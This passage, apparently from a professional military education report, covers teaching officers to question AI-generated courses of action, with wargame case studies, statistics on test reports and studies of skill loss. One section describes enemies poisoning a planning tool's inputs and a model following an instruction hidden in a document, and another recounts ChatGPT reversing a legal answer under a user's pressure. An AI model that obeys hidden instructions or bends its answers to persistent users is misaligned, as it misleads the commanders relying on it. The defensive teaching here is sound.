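A second exercise teaches distribution shift without a computer. The class gets records of ten summer road marches, calculates an average speed of 20 kilometres an hour and predicts that a 40-kilometre march will take two hours. The instructor then reveals that the march took place during the spring thaw, and that the column averaged eight kilometres an hour and took five hours. The prediction was wrong because the summer records, though accurate, included no marches through mud.

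Instructors could test officers by asking what they would want to know about a tool that passed 200 tests in the desert before using it in a winter forest exercise. In a strong answer, the officer identifies a part of the plan that could fail, such as movement times or what the sensors can see, and asks whether any test covered it. "The AI might be biased" is a weak answer.

### Why the same request gives different plans

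The software usually picks each piece of a language model's text at random, in proportion to its learned probability. Suppose that when the model names a crossing, "north" has a 60 per cent probability and "south" has 40 per cent. If ten staffs made the same request, about six would get a northern plan. Three runs would all agree only 28 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

Once the software has drawn "north", the model writes the rest of the plan, including the rationale, to fit that choice. A plan for either direction can therefore read as though the choice was never close. Some tools have a setting called temperature, and lowering it makes the software select the most likely piece of text more often. At the lowest setting, this tool would select "north" nearly every time, and a staff could mistake a 60–40 preference for certainty.

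The whole class can send the model the same request and tally on a whiteboard which crossing each run recommends. The instructor then asks what it would mean if all ten runs had recommended the northern crossing. That would show that the model strongly favours north for that request, but the staff would still have to judge from the map and what it knows about the enemy whether north is the better crossing.

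### Prompts and retrieved documents

Users can steer a plan without meaning to. Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build an AI wargame at the US Army's staff college, explains in DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* that she learned to refine the AI's first answer with increasingly precise prompts rather than accept it. This skill is useful, but a staff that refines a plan until it likes the result may have done little more than write its own preference into the prompts.

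In the demonstration, three groups ask the AI to plan the same mission. One group adds that the general likes the southern crossing, another attaches last month's report that the northern bridge is down, and the third adds nothing. Each group makes its request ten times and counts how many plans use each crossing.

Suppose the plans send the force south in six runs out of ten when the prompt includes the sentence about the general's preference, and in four out of ten when it doesn't. Students should answer that ten runs of each prompt are too few to tell whether the sentence mattered, since chance alone could easily produce that gap. If the counts were ten and two, they would have good reason to think it did.

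Other influences come from the developer. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to proofread a paragraph that mentioned Israel's war with Hamas. It stopped, citing a sensitive topic, and when he changed the example to the Second World War, it proposed cutting the reference to the conflict. Woessner, who has taught at the Army War College, suggests giving different AI systems the same ethical dilemmas so that students see how the answers differ. A planning class could give the systems the same mission and compare their answers.

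He attributes such differences to rules that programmers chose, which he calls the programmer's invisible hand. Developers write some rules, but training can also produce leanings that nobody intended, and students who look only for a programmer's motive will miss them.

### What a simulation leaves out

*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells a story from the military historian James Willbanks. In 1967, Pentagon officials fed their computers everything they could count about the Vietnam War, from ships to ammunition, and asked when the United States would win. In the usual telling, the answer was that it had already won in 1965. The story is a joke, but staffs using modern software can make the same mistake of relying only on what can be counted.

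Before seeing a simulation's results, students can write down the three events most likely to ruin the plan, then check which of them the simulation includes. Suppose the plan succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, but every run assumes that the host government will open its port, and the staff puts the chance of that at 70 per cent. If the plan fails without the port and the rest of the simulation is right, the plan's chance of success is about 63 per cent (0.9 × 0.7).

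The instructor can then present another plan with a 90 per cent success rate and ask students what must be true for that figure to apply. Those who understand the topic will name conditions that the simulation never varied.

### Stated confidence and real accuracy

A "90 per cent" may be the share of simulated battles won, or just a number that a language model generated. Users can test either kind by checking whether about 90 per cent of the plans a tool marks at 90 per cent work. If only 35 out of 50 do, staffs should treat the tool's 90 per cent as 70 per cent.

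Officers can first test how well their own confidence matches their accuracy. Each student answers 20 questions about equipment and writes down how sure they are of each answer, and the class compares confidence with marks. The class then makes the same comparison for a chatbot's answers.

One good question is whether a tool was wrong if it gave a plan an 80 per cent chance of success and the plan failed. Nobody can tell from one case, because about one in five such plans should fail even if the tool's estimates are accurate. A harder question is whether a tool is useful if it gives every plan a 70 per cent chance and 70 out of 100 succeed. Its figures are accurate, but they don't help an officer choose between plans.

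### Inputs an enemy can reach

Planning tools take in reports, messages and sensor data, and an enemy can influence some of these. Decoys can lead a tool to plan against a battalion that isn't there, and a false report can lead it to rule out a usable bridge. A language model may also follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document it reads.

Staffs have always had to watch for deception, but an AI tool can turn one false report into ten plans within seconds. The plans will be consistent with each other, and a busy staff may take this as confirmation.

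Students can learn to trace how an altered report affects a plan without learning how to attack anything. One group changes one of 20 reports on paper. The instructor runs the tool on the original and altered sets, and the other students compare the resulting plans to work out which report the first group changed. With any later plan, students should ask which of its facts rest on a single source that the enemy could have influenced.

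Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the Defense Department until December 2026 to add AI-related challenges to its cybersecurity training. Planners will still need a separate lesson, because an enemy can fool a planning tool with a decoy, such as a wooden tank, without breaking into a computer.

### Reading a test report

Suppose a supplier's report states that 97 per cent of a tool's plans were valid, and its appendix shows that reviewers passed 32 plans out of 33. This test is invented, though the percentage is the same as DASH-3's.

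Another 33 problems of the same kind might produce 30 valid plans, or 33. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here the 95 per cent interval runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. "95 per cent" means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. If the true rate is within this range, a staff that receives 100 plans should expect between about 1 and 15 faulty ones.

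More tests narrow the range to about 94.5 to 98.3 per cent if 320 of 330 plans are valid, which is still 97 per cent. However, the calculation treats each plan as independent evidence. If the 33 plans were 11 versions for each of three missions, the report would mostly show how the tool did on those three missions, and the true uncertainty would be greater.

The range also applies only to situations like those tested. If all 33 problems involved flat country in dry weather, the report contains no figure for mountains in winter. An officer who read "at least 85 per cent" as a guarantee for the mountains would make a worse mistake than one who ignored the range.

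It also matters how the supplier chose which tool to report. Suppose a ministry tests six tools, each of which produces valid plans 90 per cent of the time in the long run. The chance that at least one of them produces 32 or more valid plans out of 33 is about 61 per cent. A report on the winner alone would make an ordinary tool look exceptional. For the same reason, DASH-3's best tool would probably score somewhat lower in a second test.

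Officers should ask who decided that 32 of the 33 plans were valid. *From Reliability to Fit*, a 2026 paper from the Army War College, points out that reliability testing suits software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check whether the vehicle was there, but is harder to apply to language models that help with planning. A test report should show how often the reviewers disagreed and describe the one failure, because a late supply convoy and an attack on a hospital would each count as one invalid plan.

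To test understanding, the instructor can add 33 more valid plans from the same flat, dry country. That makes 65 valid plans out of 66, and the range rises to about 92 to 99.7 per cent. Students should be able to explain why the extra plans still do not help a brigade in the mountains.

### How technical the teaching should be

Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, who teach an AI elective at the Army's staff college, want officers to learn how AI works. In *Beyond the basic rifleman*, published by DVIDS, they compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart before they shoot it. Their students learn how developers build and train a language model and what tokens are (the pieces of text it works with). A 2025 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, goes further, arguing that users need a basic grasp of the mathematics to understand these tools'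 limitations.

Knowing the mechanics helps officers expect certain faults, such as plans that vary between runs. But an officer who can define a token still cannot open a model and find out why its plan uses the northern crossing, the way a soldier can open a jammed rifle and find the stuck cartridge. The journal's "only" is also too strong, because a user can learn that a tool doesn't account for cloud cover by checking its plans against the weather.

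Others would spend the time mainly on judgement and military history. In *Breadth or Depth*, Wadle and Venable, who work at the Naval War College and the Air Force's staff college, argue that even with AI chatbots the central issue is how best to study war in width, depth and context. RealClearHistory's *3 Essential History Courses for Military Trainees* (2025) calls history the most important field for people who fight. Woessner broadly agrees. He wants students to study AI's weaknesses, but above all to learn to reason without it, as children learn arithmetic before they get calculators. At the War College, he noticed that students readily questioned their classmates but deferred to AI.

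The earlier failures support this view, since most of them call for a specialist in weather, logistics or law. But one of Woessner's own examples shows why judgement may not be enough. He asked ChatGPT whether a country must still obey the Geneva Convention when its enemy murders millions of civilians. The answer was yes, and he argued until the answer changed to say that gross violations affect the other side's obligations, which he counts as progress.

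Yet ChatGPT's first answer was closer to the usual legal view that one side's crimes do not release the other from its duty to protect civilians. Its answer may have changed because the user was persistent and knowledgeable. An officer who knows that this happens with models would be slower to treat the new answer as proof, and would ask again in a new conversation without arguing for either side.

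In *Building a New Brain*, Jensen (2025) proposes that war colleges spend less time on general reflections about history and theory and more on operational problems, with students building AI agents. In *The Next School of War*, Jensen and Tracy (2026) describe Marine Corps University moving in that direction while keeping some history. Williams and Joyce also have their students build agents, so they support both this approach and teaching the mechanics.

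Building a small tool is probably the quickest way for officers to learn how prompts and retrieved documents affect a plan, because they have to write the prompt and choose the documents themselves. They may also learn about the bureaucratic and cultural obstacles to new technology, which is why Jensen (2024), in *The classroom is a battle lab*, counts even failed student projects as successes. That knowledge is useful, but it won't help officers spot flaws in a plan, such as a bad river crossing.

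Homemade tools could also add to the opacity the course is meant to address. Joyce imagines a million soldiers making the Army the world's largest software developer. Each tool would have its own prompt, and few would have a test report. An officer who inherited a tool from a predecessor might know less about it than about a commercial product.

Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, object that Jensen's small, elite schools would not prepare the wider force. They want officers to practise with and without AI, and warn that teaching scepticism too sternly could put people off the tools altogether.

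These arguments are mostly based on classroom experience. All 130 students in the staff-college elective built an agent, though nearly two-thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operations. That is a good result for a course on building agents, but it doesn't show whether the students could find a fault in a machine-generated COA. A fair comparison would test officers from each kind of course on the same mix of sound and faulty COAs.

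Until someone runs that comparison, a sensible course would teach every planner all the syllabus topics, through examples rather than theory, and leave most of the timetable to planning and history. Instructors and a few volunteers from each class should also each build a simple planning tool. They could then swap tools and look for faults, since people may test their own tool only on the problems they had in mind when they built it.

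### Mathematics to keep and to leave out

Planners need percentages, weighted sums and simple probability. It is also worth memorising that if a test of *n* independent plans finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 9 per cent for 33 plans. Planners can do without the calculus that adjusts a model's values during training, the matrix algebra inside the model and the proof behind the Wilson interval. They don't need to write code either, although Congress put coding on its list of topics in 2019.

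If a supplier claims that retraining has fixed a fault, officers who have not been taught the harder mathematics cannot judge whether the method was likely to work. They can only ask for new tests on the problems the tool used to get wrong. They will also find it hard to tell whether a fault comes from the prompt, the data or the model itself, so they may spend an afternoon rewording a request when the simulation needs fixing. A headquarters that relies on these tools therefore needs a specialist it can call.

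The course should still include probability. An officer who doesn't understand it may abandon a good tool after one failure or trust a poor one after ten successes. A tool that fails one time in five has about an 11 per cent chance of producing ten good plans in a row.

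## Fitting the teaching into officer schools without losing unaided planning skill

The syllabus needs classroom hours, and an officer school has few to spare. A school has to decide what to drop, who will teach the new material and how much planning its students should still do without AI.

The US Army Command and General Staff College (CGSC) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has tried several approaches. Its ten-month staff course prepares majors to plan for large formations such as divisions and corps. The course takes in about 1,200 students a year (Cupp, *Teaching Professional Military Education Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), though the class of 2026 had 966 (CGSC Foundation, *Honored tradition opens CGSOC Class of 2026 academic year*, 2025).

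### Core course or elective

In spring 2026, 130 students, about 13 per cent of the class, took CGSC's 48-hour AI elective. A headquarters that received five graduates of that class at random would have a 49 per cent chance of getting none who had taken it.

An elective lets instructors test material on volunteers and change it quickly. But it misses the officers who dislike AI tools or see no use for them, and those officers will have to brief machine-generated COAs too. DVIDS reports that the college will move some of the elective's lessons into the first core lessons of the year. One instructor expects nearly three times as many students to leave with AI skills next year, which would be almost 390 officers, still only about 40 percent of a class of 966.

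The college plans to put Maven Smart System into the core course (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). A CGSC official says the aim is "system parity", meaning that graduates already know the software their next unit uses. Army trainers at Fort Leavenworth are also writing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators. If the core course taught only how to operate Maven, only the elective's students would have studied why its models behave as they do.

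The syllabus therefore belongs in the core course, and building agents can stay in the elective.

### A separate block or part of every exercise

The School of Advanced Military Studies, a second-year planning school at Fort Leavenworth, began by teaching AI in a separate three-day module in July 2025. The module had ten and a half hours of class time, according to Yandura (2025) in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*, and covered AI theory, ethics, several tools and how to lead an organisation that uses AI. The school then planned to use AI in its next operational planning exercise.

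A separate block is easy to schedule, and an instructor can check that everyone attended. However, students who learn in July that a tool's ratings of its own plans are too high may forget this in November, when they are tired and the tool has given them a finished matrix. Exercises give them practice in remembering the lesson.

The best-documented exercise is a CGSC wargame from 12 November 2025, described in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* by the instructors and students who ran it. Two groups of 16 officers spent three days developing courses of action for a campaign in the Pacific, then had a language model work out the result of each turn. Beforehand, they had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overriding the model.

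The official DVIDS account reports nine full turns, compared with about two in a normal day with dice. The participants' own account is less clear, reporting that both AI-supported groups completed nine turns "in total" in under three hours, while manual groups finished one or two in that time. The AI-supported groups were four and a half times as fast as the quickest manual groups if they played nine turns each, but only a little over twice as fast if they played nine between them. The participants also count the nine turns as 900, because the model calculated many random outcomes within each one. Those repeats all used the same assumptions, so they gave students no more planning practice than nine turns would.

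Speed has some teaching value, because a group that plays more turns sees more of its plan's consequences. On the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a forward base that the supply planners had missed. Students also had to correct the model by raising the enemy's lethality, because it underestimated how densely the enemy could fire missiles.

The participants also report that the AI-supported groups identified 40 per cent more risks than the manual ones, but they don't explain how anyone counted the risks. Groups that play several times as many turns have more chances to come across risks, so even a careful count wouldn't show that they understood their plan better.

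In a second CGSC wargame, students had good reason to question the model. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a turn in which a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model left the friendly force at 75 per cent strength and the enemy at 40. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked why. According to the model's explanation, the result assumed fully effective air and artillery support, whereas the staff had assumed the support would achieve little.

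They reran the turn. Friendly strength fell to 65 per cent with weak artillery, 70 with weak air support and 55 with both. The participants concluded that the model's logic had been sound. The reruns usefully show that the result depended on the supporting fire, but not that 75 per cent was the right figure for strong support. Each version was also run only once, so a five-point difference could be due to chance.

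The same students found that a long prompt listing every friendly action skewed results towards the friendly side, while a short one gave results that they judged by eye to be more realistic. Still, a class that sees a few extra paragraphs of detail turn a battle in its favour learns something that a lecture on prompts might not teach.

Hochfellner proposes building reflection into exercises of this kind by having students plan with simulation support, then take compulsory pauses to examine how they used the tool. A good schedule would have a short teaching block before the first AI-supported exercise, so that students know what to look for, and a review after each exercise, because they may otherwise remember only that the tool was fast.

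### What the new hours displace

The AI elective runs 48 hours, twice as long as the CGSC logistics elective that Cupp describes. By the Army's planning factors, that is also enough time for 19 manual wargames, each covering one COA in three turns. Few schools would use the time that way, but an AI course could replace that much planning practice.

Marine Corps University takes much of the time for the new teaching from seminars. Jensen and Tracy, who are leading the changes there, complain that students elsewhere in military education spend longer on Thucydides and the American Civil War than on modern war plans. They are adding classified lessons, wargames and work for operational headquarters. Both they and the Marine Corps Association want to keep history and theory alongside the classified teaching. The effect of reading less history may be hard to notice at first, because students can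 still pass a planning exercise the following week.

Some courses save time by shortening the reading. In Cupp's logistics elective, an AI tool condensed readings of 100 to 150 pages into summaries of four or five. All 12 students in the first class agreed that the course had met their expectations. But nobody compared how much they learned with how much students learn from the full texts, and planners also need to practise finding the page in an annex that changes the plan.

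Other schools add AI sessions outside the main course. The US Naval War College held AI workshops for incoming students on 30 July 2026, including talks on law and cybersecurity. DVIDS's *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses* (2026) lists speakers from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and the Navy's legal branch, among others. An introductory day takes almost no time from the main course, but students can't yet apply what they learn to a plan.

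By contrast, Eagle Adler, a CGSC exercise with German officers, adds about 100 hours of planning. Hauck (2026) reports in *Acetate, AI, and doctrine* that students draw on clear plastic sheets laid over paper maps, and that the 2026 exercise also used AI to help produce planning documents. A school that can't add 100 hours could still have officers debate and draw the plan on a paper map, then use AI to help write it up.

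### Who teaches it

Instructors can learn to run the software fairly quickly. In February 2026, the Army spent a week training people to teach Maven. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes another week-long course, where instructors from 11 training centres worked on problems they brought from their own units. The team behind the November wargame thinks any motivated faculty team or staff could run one after three to five days of preparation.

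It takes longer to find an instructor who can tell that a well-formatted plan would fail than one who can teach the software. A software trainer may know every menu in Maven but not notice that a division can't cross a river in the time the plan allows. A tactics instructor would notice, but might not know why all ten AI-generated options assume the same crossing time. The obvious solution is to pair the two, at least for the exercises.

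Marine Corps University is trying to give individual instructors both kinds of knowledge. It sends historians to learn about satellite orbits and political scientists to study how the services coordinate their fires. This should help instructors judge plans that involve unfamiliar equipment, but it takes faculty time in addition to the students' hours.

At the School of Advanced Military Studies, six students designed the AI module for the next class, with two faculty members as mentors, and the faculty adopted it almost unchanged. Students may well know the tools better than their teachers, but they leave every summer, so permanent staff have to keep the lesson plans and rerun the demonstrations when the software changes.

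Someone other than the course's teachers should also evaluate it. The people who built the November wargame also wrote the account of its success, and they now want AI-supported wargaming to be the default in every CGSC planning exercise from the 2026–27 academic year. A decision about the whole college needs results from someone with less at stake.

### Classified tools and allied students

Students can't always practice with the tools they will use in a headquarters. CamoGPT, the Army chatbot that Cupp's course used, has no classified material in its knowledge base, and in 2025 it had no Army-specific data beyond its initial training. Instructors can use it to show how prompts change a plan, but not to find out how a classified planning tool handles real sensor data.

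Marine Corps University has responded by moving more of its teaching into secure rooms. Jensen and Tracy note that large bases already have these rooms, so part-time students can take classified seminars there. Teaching in secure rooms gives students realistic data but is difficult for a course with many foreign officers. CGSC's class of 2026 had 120 international students from 92 countries, about one in eight. Four of them were in the November wargame's two groups, and the organisers shared files through Google Drive so that everyone could take part.

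Other students have used a commercial model instead of the military's own tools. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a CGSC group that used Claude in an unclassified exercise. The group had no intelligence officer and had to work out which of five plans the enemy was following. After 40 reports, the model gave one plan a probability of 60 to 65 per cent and another 30 to 35 per cent. The students thought it gave too little weight to the enemy's heavy bridging equipment, but they let it continue so that they had a contrary view to argue with.

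That was a good use of the disagreement. The account doesn't record whose estimate was better, though, and the group had used AI to replace the specialist best placed to catch the AI's mistakes. An instructor running this exercise should have students write down their own odds before they see the model's, and should reveal at the end what the enemy was doing.

Most of the teaching can use unclassified tools, but officers who will later use a classified system need at least one session with it to learn how its data, scoring rule and test record differ from the classroom version's. Allied officers who aren't allowed to see the system could work through the same problem on paper during that session, as long as the school doesn't mark them on the software.

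### Programmes outside the US services

The British staff course lasts 11 months, and 260 students from the UK and 50 partner countries took it in 2024–25. Its organisers encouraged them to use language models in a three-week research project, according to the Defence Academy's *Advanced Command and Staff Course symposium explores key defence concepts* (2025). Expert panels then questioned the students about their findings. Answering questions about AI-assisted work helps prepare officers to brief a commander, but a research report, unlike a military plan, doesn't have to work against an enemy who responds to it.

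The *Modulkatalog 2026* of the Führungsakademie der Bundeswehr, Germany's staff college, lists more than 50 short courses. None has AI in its title, although the subject could easily come up in those on wargaming and digitalisation. The catalogue does not include the college's long general staff course. German officers encounter AI planning tools through exchanges such as Eagle Adler.

A reading on The Runway, the Australian air force's learning site, proposes turning senior military colleges into "battle labs", where students and faculty help improve AI tools while they learn. The learning outcomes include evaluating the reforms this would require. An American article in War on the Rocks makes the same proposal.

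*The Focus, Methods, and Implementation Approaches of AI Empowering Innovation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, China, is about using AI to help teach military theory. Teaching with AI is a separate skill from questioning its plans. China's military press does take the need for questioning seriously. The South China Morning Post reports that an article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, called models' tendency to endorse their users' errors a "severe threat" and warned of harm to command decisions. This tendency would be a good subject for a lesson, but the article doesn't show what Chinese officers learn in class.

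The table compares the programmes by what students practise. "Doubt" means checking or challenging the tool's output.

| Programme | Use of the tools | Doubt | Outcome reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CGSC elective, 2026 | Building agents | Indirect, through learning how models work | All 130 students built an agent |
| CGSC wargame, November 2025 | Model adjudicates each turn | Students corrected the model's errors | Number of turns; 40 per cent more risks, with no method given |
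| Second CGSC wargame | Model adjudicates; students compare prompts | Students questioned and reran a turn | Participants' judgement of realism |
| School of Advanced Military Studies, 2025 | Several chatbots and other tools | Lessons on theory and ethics | Students' comments |
| Naval War College workshops, 2026 | Talks on applications | Talks on law and cybersecurity | None |
| Marine Corps University | AI in planning and wargames | Planned classes on what models cannot solve | University says it is too early to judge |
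| British staff course, 2025 | Language models for research | Experts questioned the findings | None |

Most of these programmes teach some doubt, usually as a by-product of using the tool. None of the reported outcomes shows whether students accepted fewer bad plans afterwards. Marine Corps University has at least begun piloting ways to assess students on a task close to officers' real work, which is writing a commander's estimate under time pressure and with uncertain information.

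### Planning by hand first, or training as officers will fight

Woessner wants students to learn to reason without AI first. When he taught statistics, he made students work out regressions with a simple calculator, because doing the steps themselves helped them later understand what the software was doing. Similarly, a planner who has built a COA by hand knows where the difficult choices are. An officer who has struggled to get three battalions over two bridges will check the bridges first when an AI-generated COA shows the crossing taking an hour.

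Woessner proposes AI-free checkpoints throughout the year, such as written tests, discussions and oral exams. He notes that students sometimes fail the oral exams, so the exams are a real check. James Lacey of Marine Corps University, whom Woessner is answering, is more permissive and describes a student whose AI predicted the questions in an oral exam. An examiner can get around this by asking about the student's own plan, such as what would happen if the southern bridge closed at noon.

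Those who favour training with the tools point out that officers will have them at work. A graduate who first uses Maven in a crisis will have to learn its faults then. Staffs also need practice at dividing work between people and software, which a manual exercise can't provide. Students already use AI whether or not the school teaches it, so a long ban might only lead them to hide it from instructors.

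CGSC's instructors try to teach AI skills without weakening students' ability to plan unaided. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that students first need a sound grasp of the planning process, but get access to AI tools early in the year. In the first exercises they mainly discuss possible uses. They then apply simple AI skills to particular planning steps, and by the final exercises they design their own tools.

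The right order also depends on the student. A lieutenant who has never planned an attack has no planning skill to lose, but relying on AI early could prevent that skill from forming. Most majors have planned before, though perhaps not often or well, and are more at risk of losing the skill they have. A branch school for lieutenants therefore has good reason to keep AI out of planning exercises for longer than a staff college does.

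### What studies of skill loss found

Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, borrow three terms from medical research. Never-skilling means failing to develop a skill because AI does the work from the start. Deskilling means losing a skill one already had. Mis-skilling means reinforcing the wrong habits through AI use, so that a planner might become good at prompting without being able to judge the AI's plan. They also describe cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking to AI and engage less with the problem.

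The clearest evidence of never-skilling comes from a school experiment. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey during mathematics practice. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a second used a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and a third had only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than the group that had practised without AI, while the hint group did about as well as the group without AI.

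Good results in practice exercises can therefore hide poor learning. A planning group might produce its best matrix of the year with AI but understand it less well than a group with a worse matrix understands its own. The experiment also suggests that having the tool ask questions or criticise a student's COA, instead of writing one, could help.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 per cent in a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

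*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) measured mental effort more directly, by recording the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. The group that used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 who wrote without help. The groups were small, and weaker connectivity doesn't prove a loss of skill. But a staff officer who can't recall a plan soon after producing it will have trouble briefing it.

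Medicine provides evidence of deskilling. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so another change at the centres might explain some or all of the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

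Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. In its most relevant experiment, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. How well they kept those mental skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was on.

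None of these studies tested military planning. The school and programming experiments are the closest match for officers learning something new, but they measured individuals over hours or weeks, while a staff learns as a team over months. The doctors repeated their task many times a week, whereas a battalion planner may go through the full planning process only a few times a year. The planner's skill could fade even without AI, and using a tool to do the planning on two of those occasions would remove much of the practice.

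The pilots' results are probably the best warning for planners. Drawing symbols on a map resembles hand-flying, a skill the pilots kept fairly well. Knowing where every unit should be and noticing that a report doesn't fit are more like the thinking the pilots found hard. Together, the studies are a good reason to keep regular unaided practice and to have students think before they see the tool's answer, but they don't show how many unaided exercises a school needs each year.

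### A sample ten-month timetable

The timetable below adds 24 hours of teaching for each officer, the same as one ordinary CGSC elective and half as much as the AI elective. A staff college would hold the planning exercises anyway.

| Month | Planning work | AI tools | New hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Each officer plans a small operation alone; each group plans a brigade attack | Off | 0 |
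| 2 | Mission analysis and COA development by hand; lessons on machine learning | Classroom demonstrations only | 10 |
| 3 | Division exercise | On for half the groups | 6 for those groups |
| 4 | Manual wargame; individual oral exam | Off | 0 |
| 5 | Corps exercise | On for the other half | 6 for those groups |
| 6 | Campaign planning, including supply and ports | Off | 0 |
| 7 | Campaign exercise with planted errors in some plans | On | 6 |
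| 8 | Electives, including one on building a tool | Depends on the elective | 0 |
| 9 | Final exercise, in which the network fails halfway | On, then off | 2 |
| 10 | Another small operation planned alone; final oral exam | Off | 0 |

The six hours in month 3 or 5 consist of two hours on the tool, as in the November wargame, and four hours of review spread through the exercise. In every aided exercise, each group writes at least one COA of its own and names its preferred option before it opens the tool's list, because the first machine-generated plan may otherwise shape the whole discussion. The reviews cover a few decisions in detail, including one where the group followed the tool and one where it didn't.

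In month 9, the instructors switch off the tool without warning and give each group two hours to change its plan, for example because the enemy has taken a bridge. A group that understood the plan can adapt it with a map and a pencil, while one that only edited the tool's text will probably have to start again. Officers who need a classified tool can have their session with it in month 7, after they have learned to question an unclassified one.

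The split in months 3 and 5 lets the school test whether AI help harms learning. A class of 966 makes about 60 groups of 16, so the school can randomly assign 30 of them to use AI in month 3. In month 4, every officer takes the same oral exam without AI, with examiners who don't know which groups used it. If the officers who used AI explain and adapt a plan less well, the school should move the first aided exercise later in the year. If they do as well as the others, the school has some grounds for introducing the tools sooner, though one exam can't show whether the skill will last two years after graduation.

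## Questioning a machine-generated plan, step by step

To question a machine-generated COA, students need to know where to start and what to do with the answers. The procedure below fits inside the US Army's planning process. Research supports several of the steps separately, but there seems to be no published trial of a staff using all of them together.

| Step | When | Sign that the staff is doing it badly |
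| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the intent, the criteria and their weights | End of mission analysis | Someone fills in the weights after seeing the ranking |
| 2. Sketch one COA by hand | Start of COA development | Nobody would be willing to brief the sketch |
| 3. Record the inputs and the tool's version | COA development | Nobody can say which report a figure came from |
| 4. Apply the five tests | COA development | Every plan passes and there are no calculations on paper |
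| 5. List the assumptions each plan needs | COA development | The list has only safe entries, such as "the enemy will resist" |
| 6. Repeat the run and count | Before COA analysis | The staff stops when it likes the answer |
| 7. Change one input at a time | Before COA analysis | The staff changes figures it is sure of and leaves the doubtful ones |
| 8. Change the weights | Before COA analysis | The staff tries weights until its favourite wins |
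| 9. Have an opposing team attack the plan | COA analysis | The attackers helped to write the plan |
| 10. Compare it with the hand-made COA or a second tool | COA comparison | The staff treats agreement as proof |
| 11. Record why the commander accepted, changed or rejected it | COA approval | The reason is the tool's own rationale, pasted in |

### Before anyone runs the tool

A headquarters should judge the tool itself well before the mission. Perry suggests assessing a language model much as a commander assesses a lieutenant, by its character, competence and control. Character means its output fits military ethics, and competence means it stays accurate when the data are messy or unfamiliar. Control means people can trace and override what it produces. He gives each measure a weight, from 0.8 for privacy to 1.5 for factual knowledge and for staying accurate when a user tries to mislead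 the model.

Perry's ratings are no longer much use, because they cover models from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. The test scores also used such different scales that he couldn't multiply them by his weights, and he found no data on control. As a stopgap, he gives commanders two questions to ask. Can I understand why the tool recommended this COA? Can I trace its output to particular inputs, and establish who is responsible if it is wrong? The steps in this section help more with the second question than the first.

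Once the mission arrives, and before opening the tool, the staff writes down the commander's intent, the criteria for a good plan, and the weight of each criterion. If they wait until they have seen a plan, they can easily persuade themselves that the right weights are the ones that favour it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that better data or prompts cannot settle which objective should dominate or which risks are acceptable, so somebody with authority has to choose.

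Limits belong on the same sheet. In *Alexa, Write my OPORD*, Wong imagines a planning team whose tool first proposes three unacceptable COAs, which exceed the unit's authority or extend the attack into the enemy's mainland. The team gets usable plans only after defining its constraints better. The fictional tool also keeps confusing "delay", "disrupt" and "destroy", which are tasks with different effects. A real staff can guard against this with little effort by defining its task verbs in the prompt.

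The hand-made COA can be rough, and a recorded discussion would do. The Modern War Institute reports that at a training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a brigade's officers talked for 20 minutes while software transcribed them, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. A school could also divide the work between students who use AI and students who don't. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 students analysed a mission in the traditional way while two others used AI agents.

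The staff should keep its sketch out of the prompt. If the tool sees the sketch and then produces a similar plan, the staff can't tell whether the tool would have produced that plan anyway. For creative work, RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (2026) recommends instead that users add "here's what I think" to a request and give the model their own idea. This may well produce a better draft, and the staff can share its sketch in a later run.

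### Inputs, tests and assumptions

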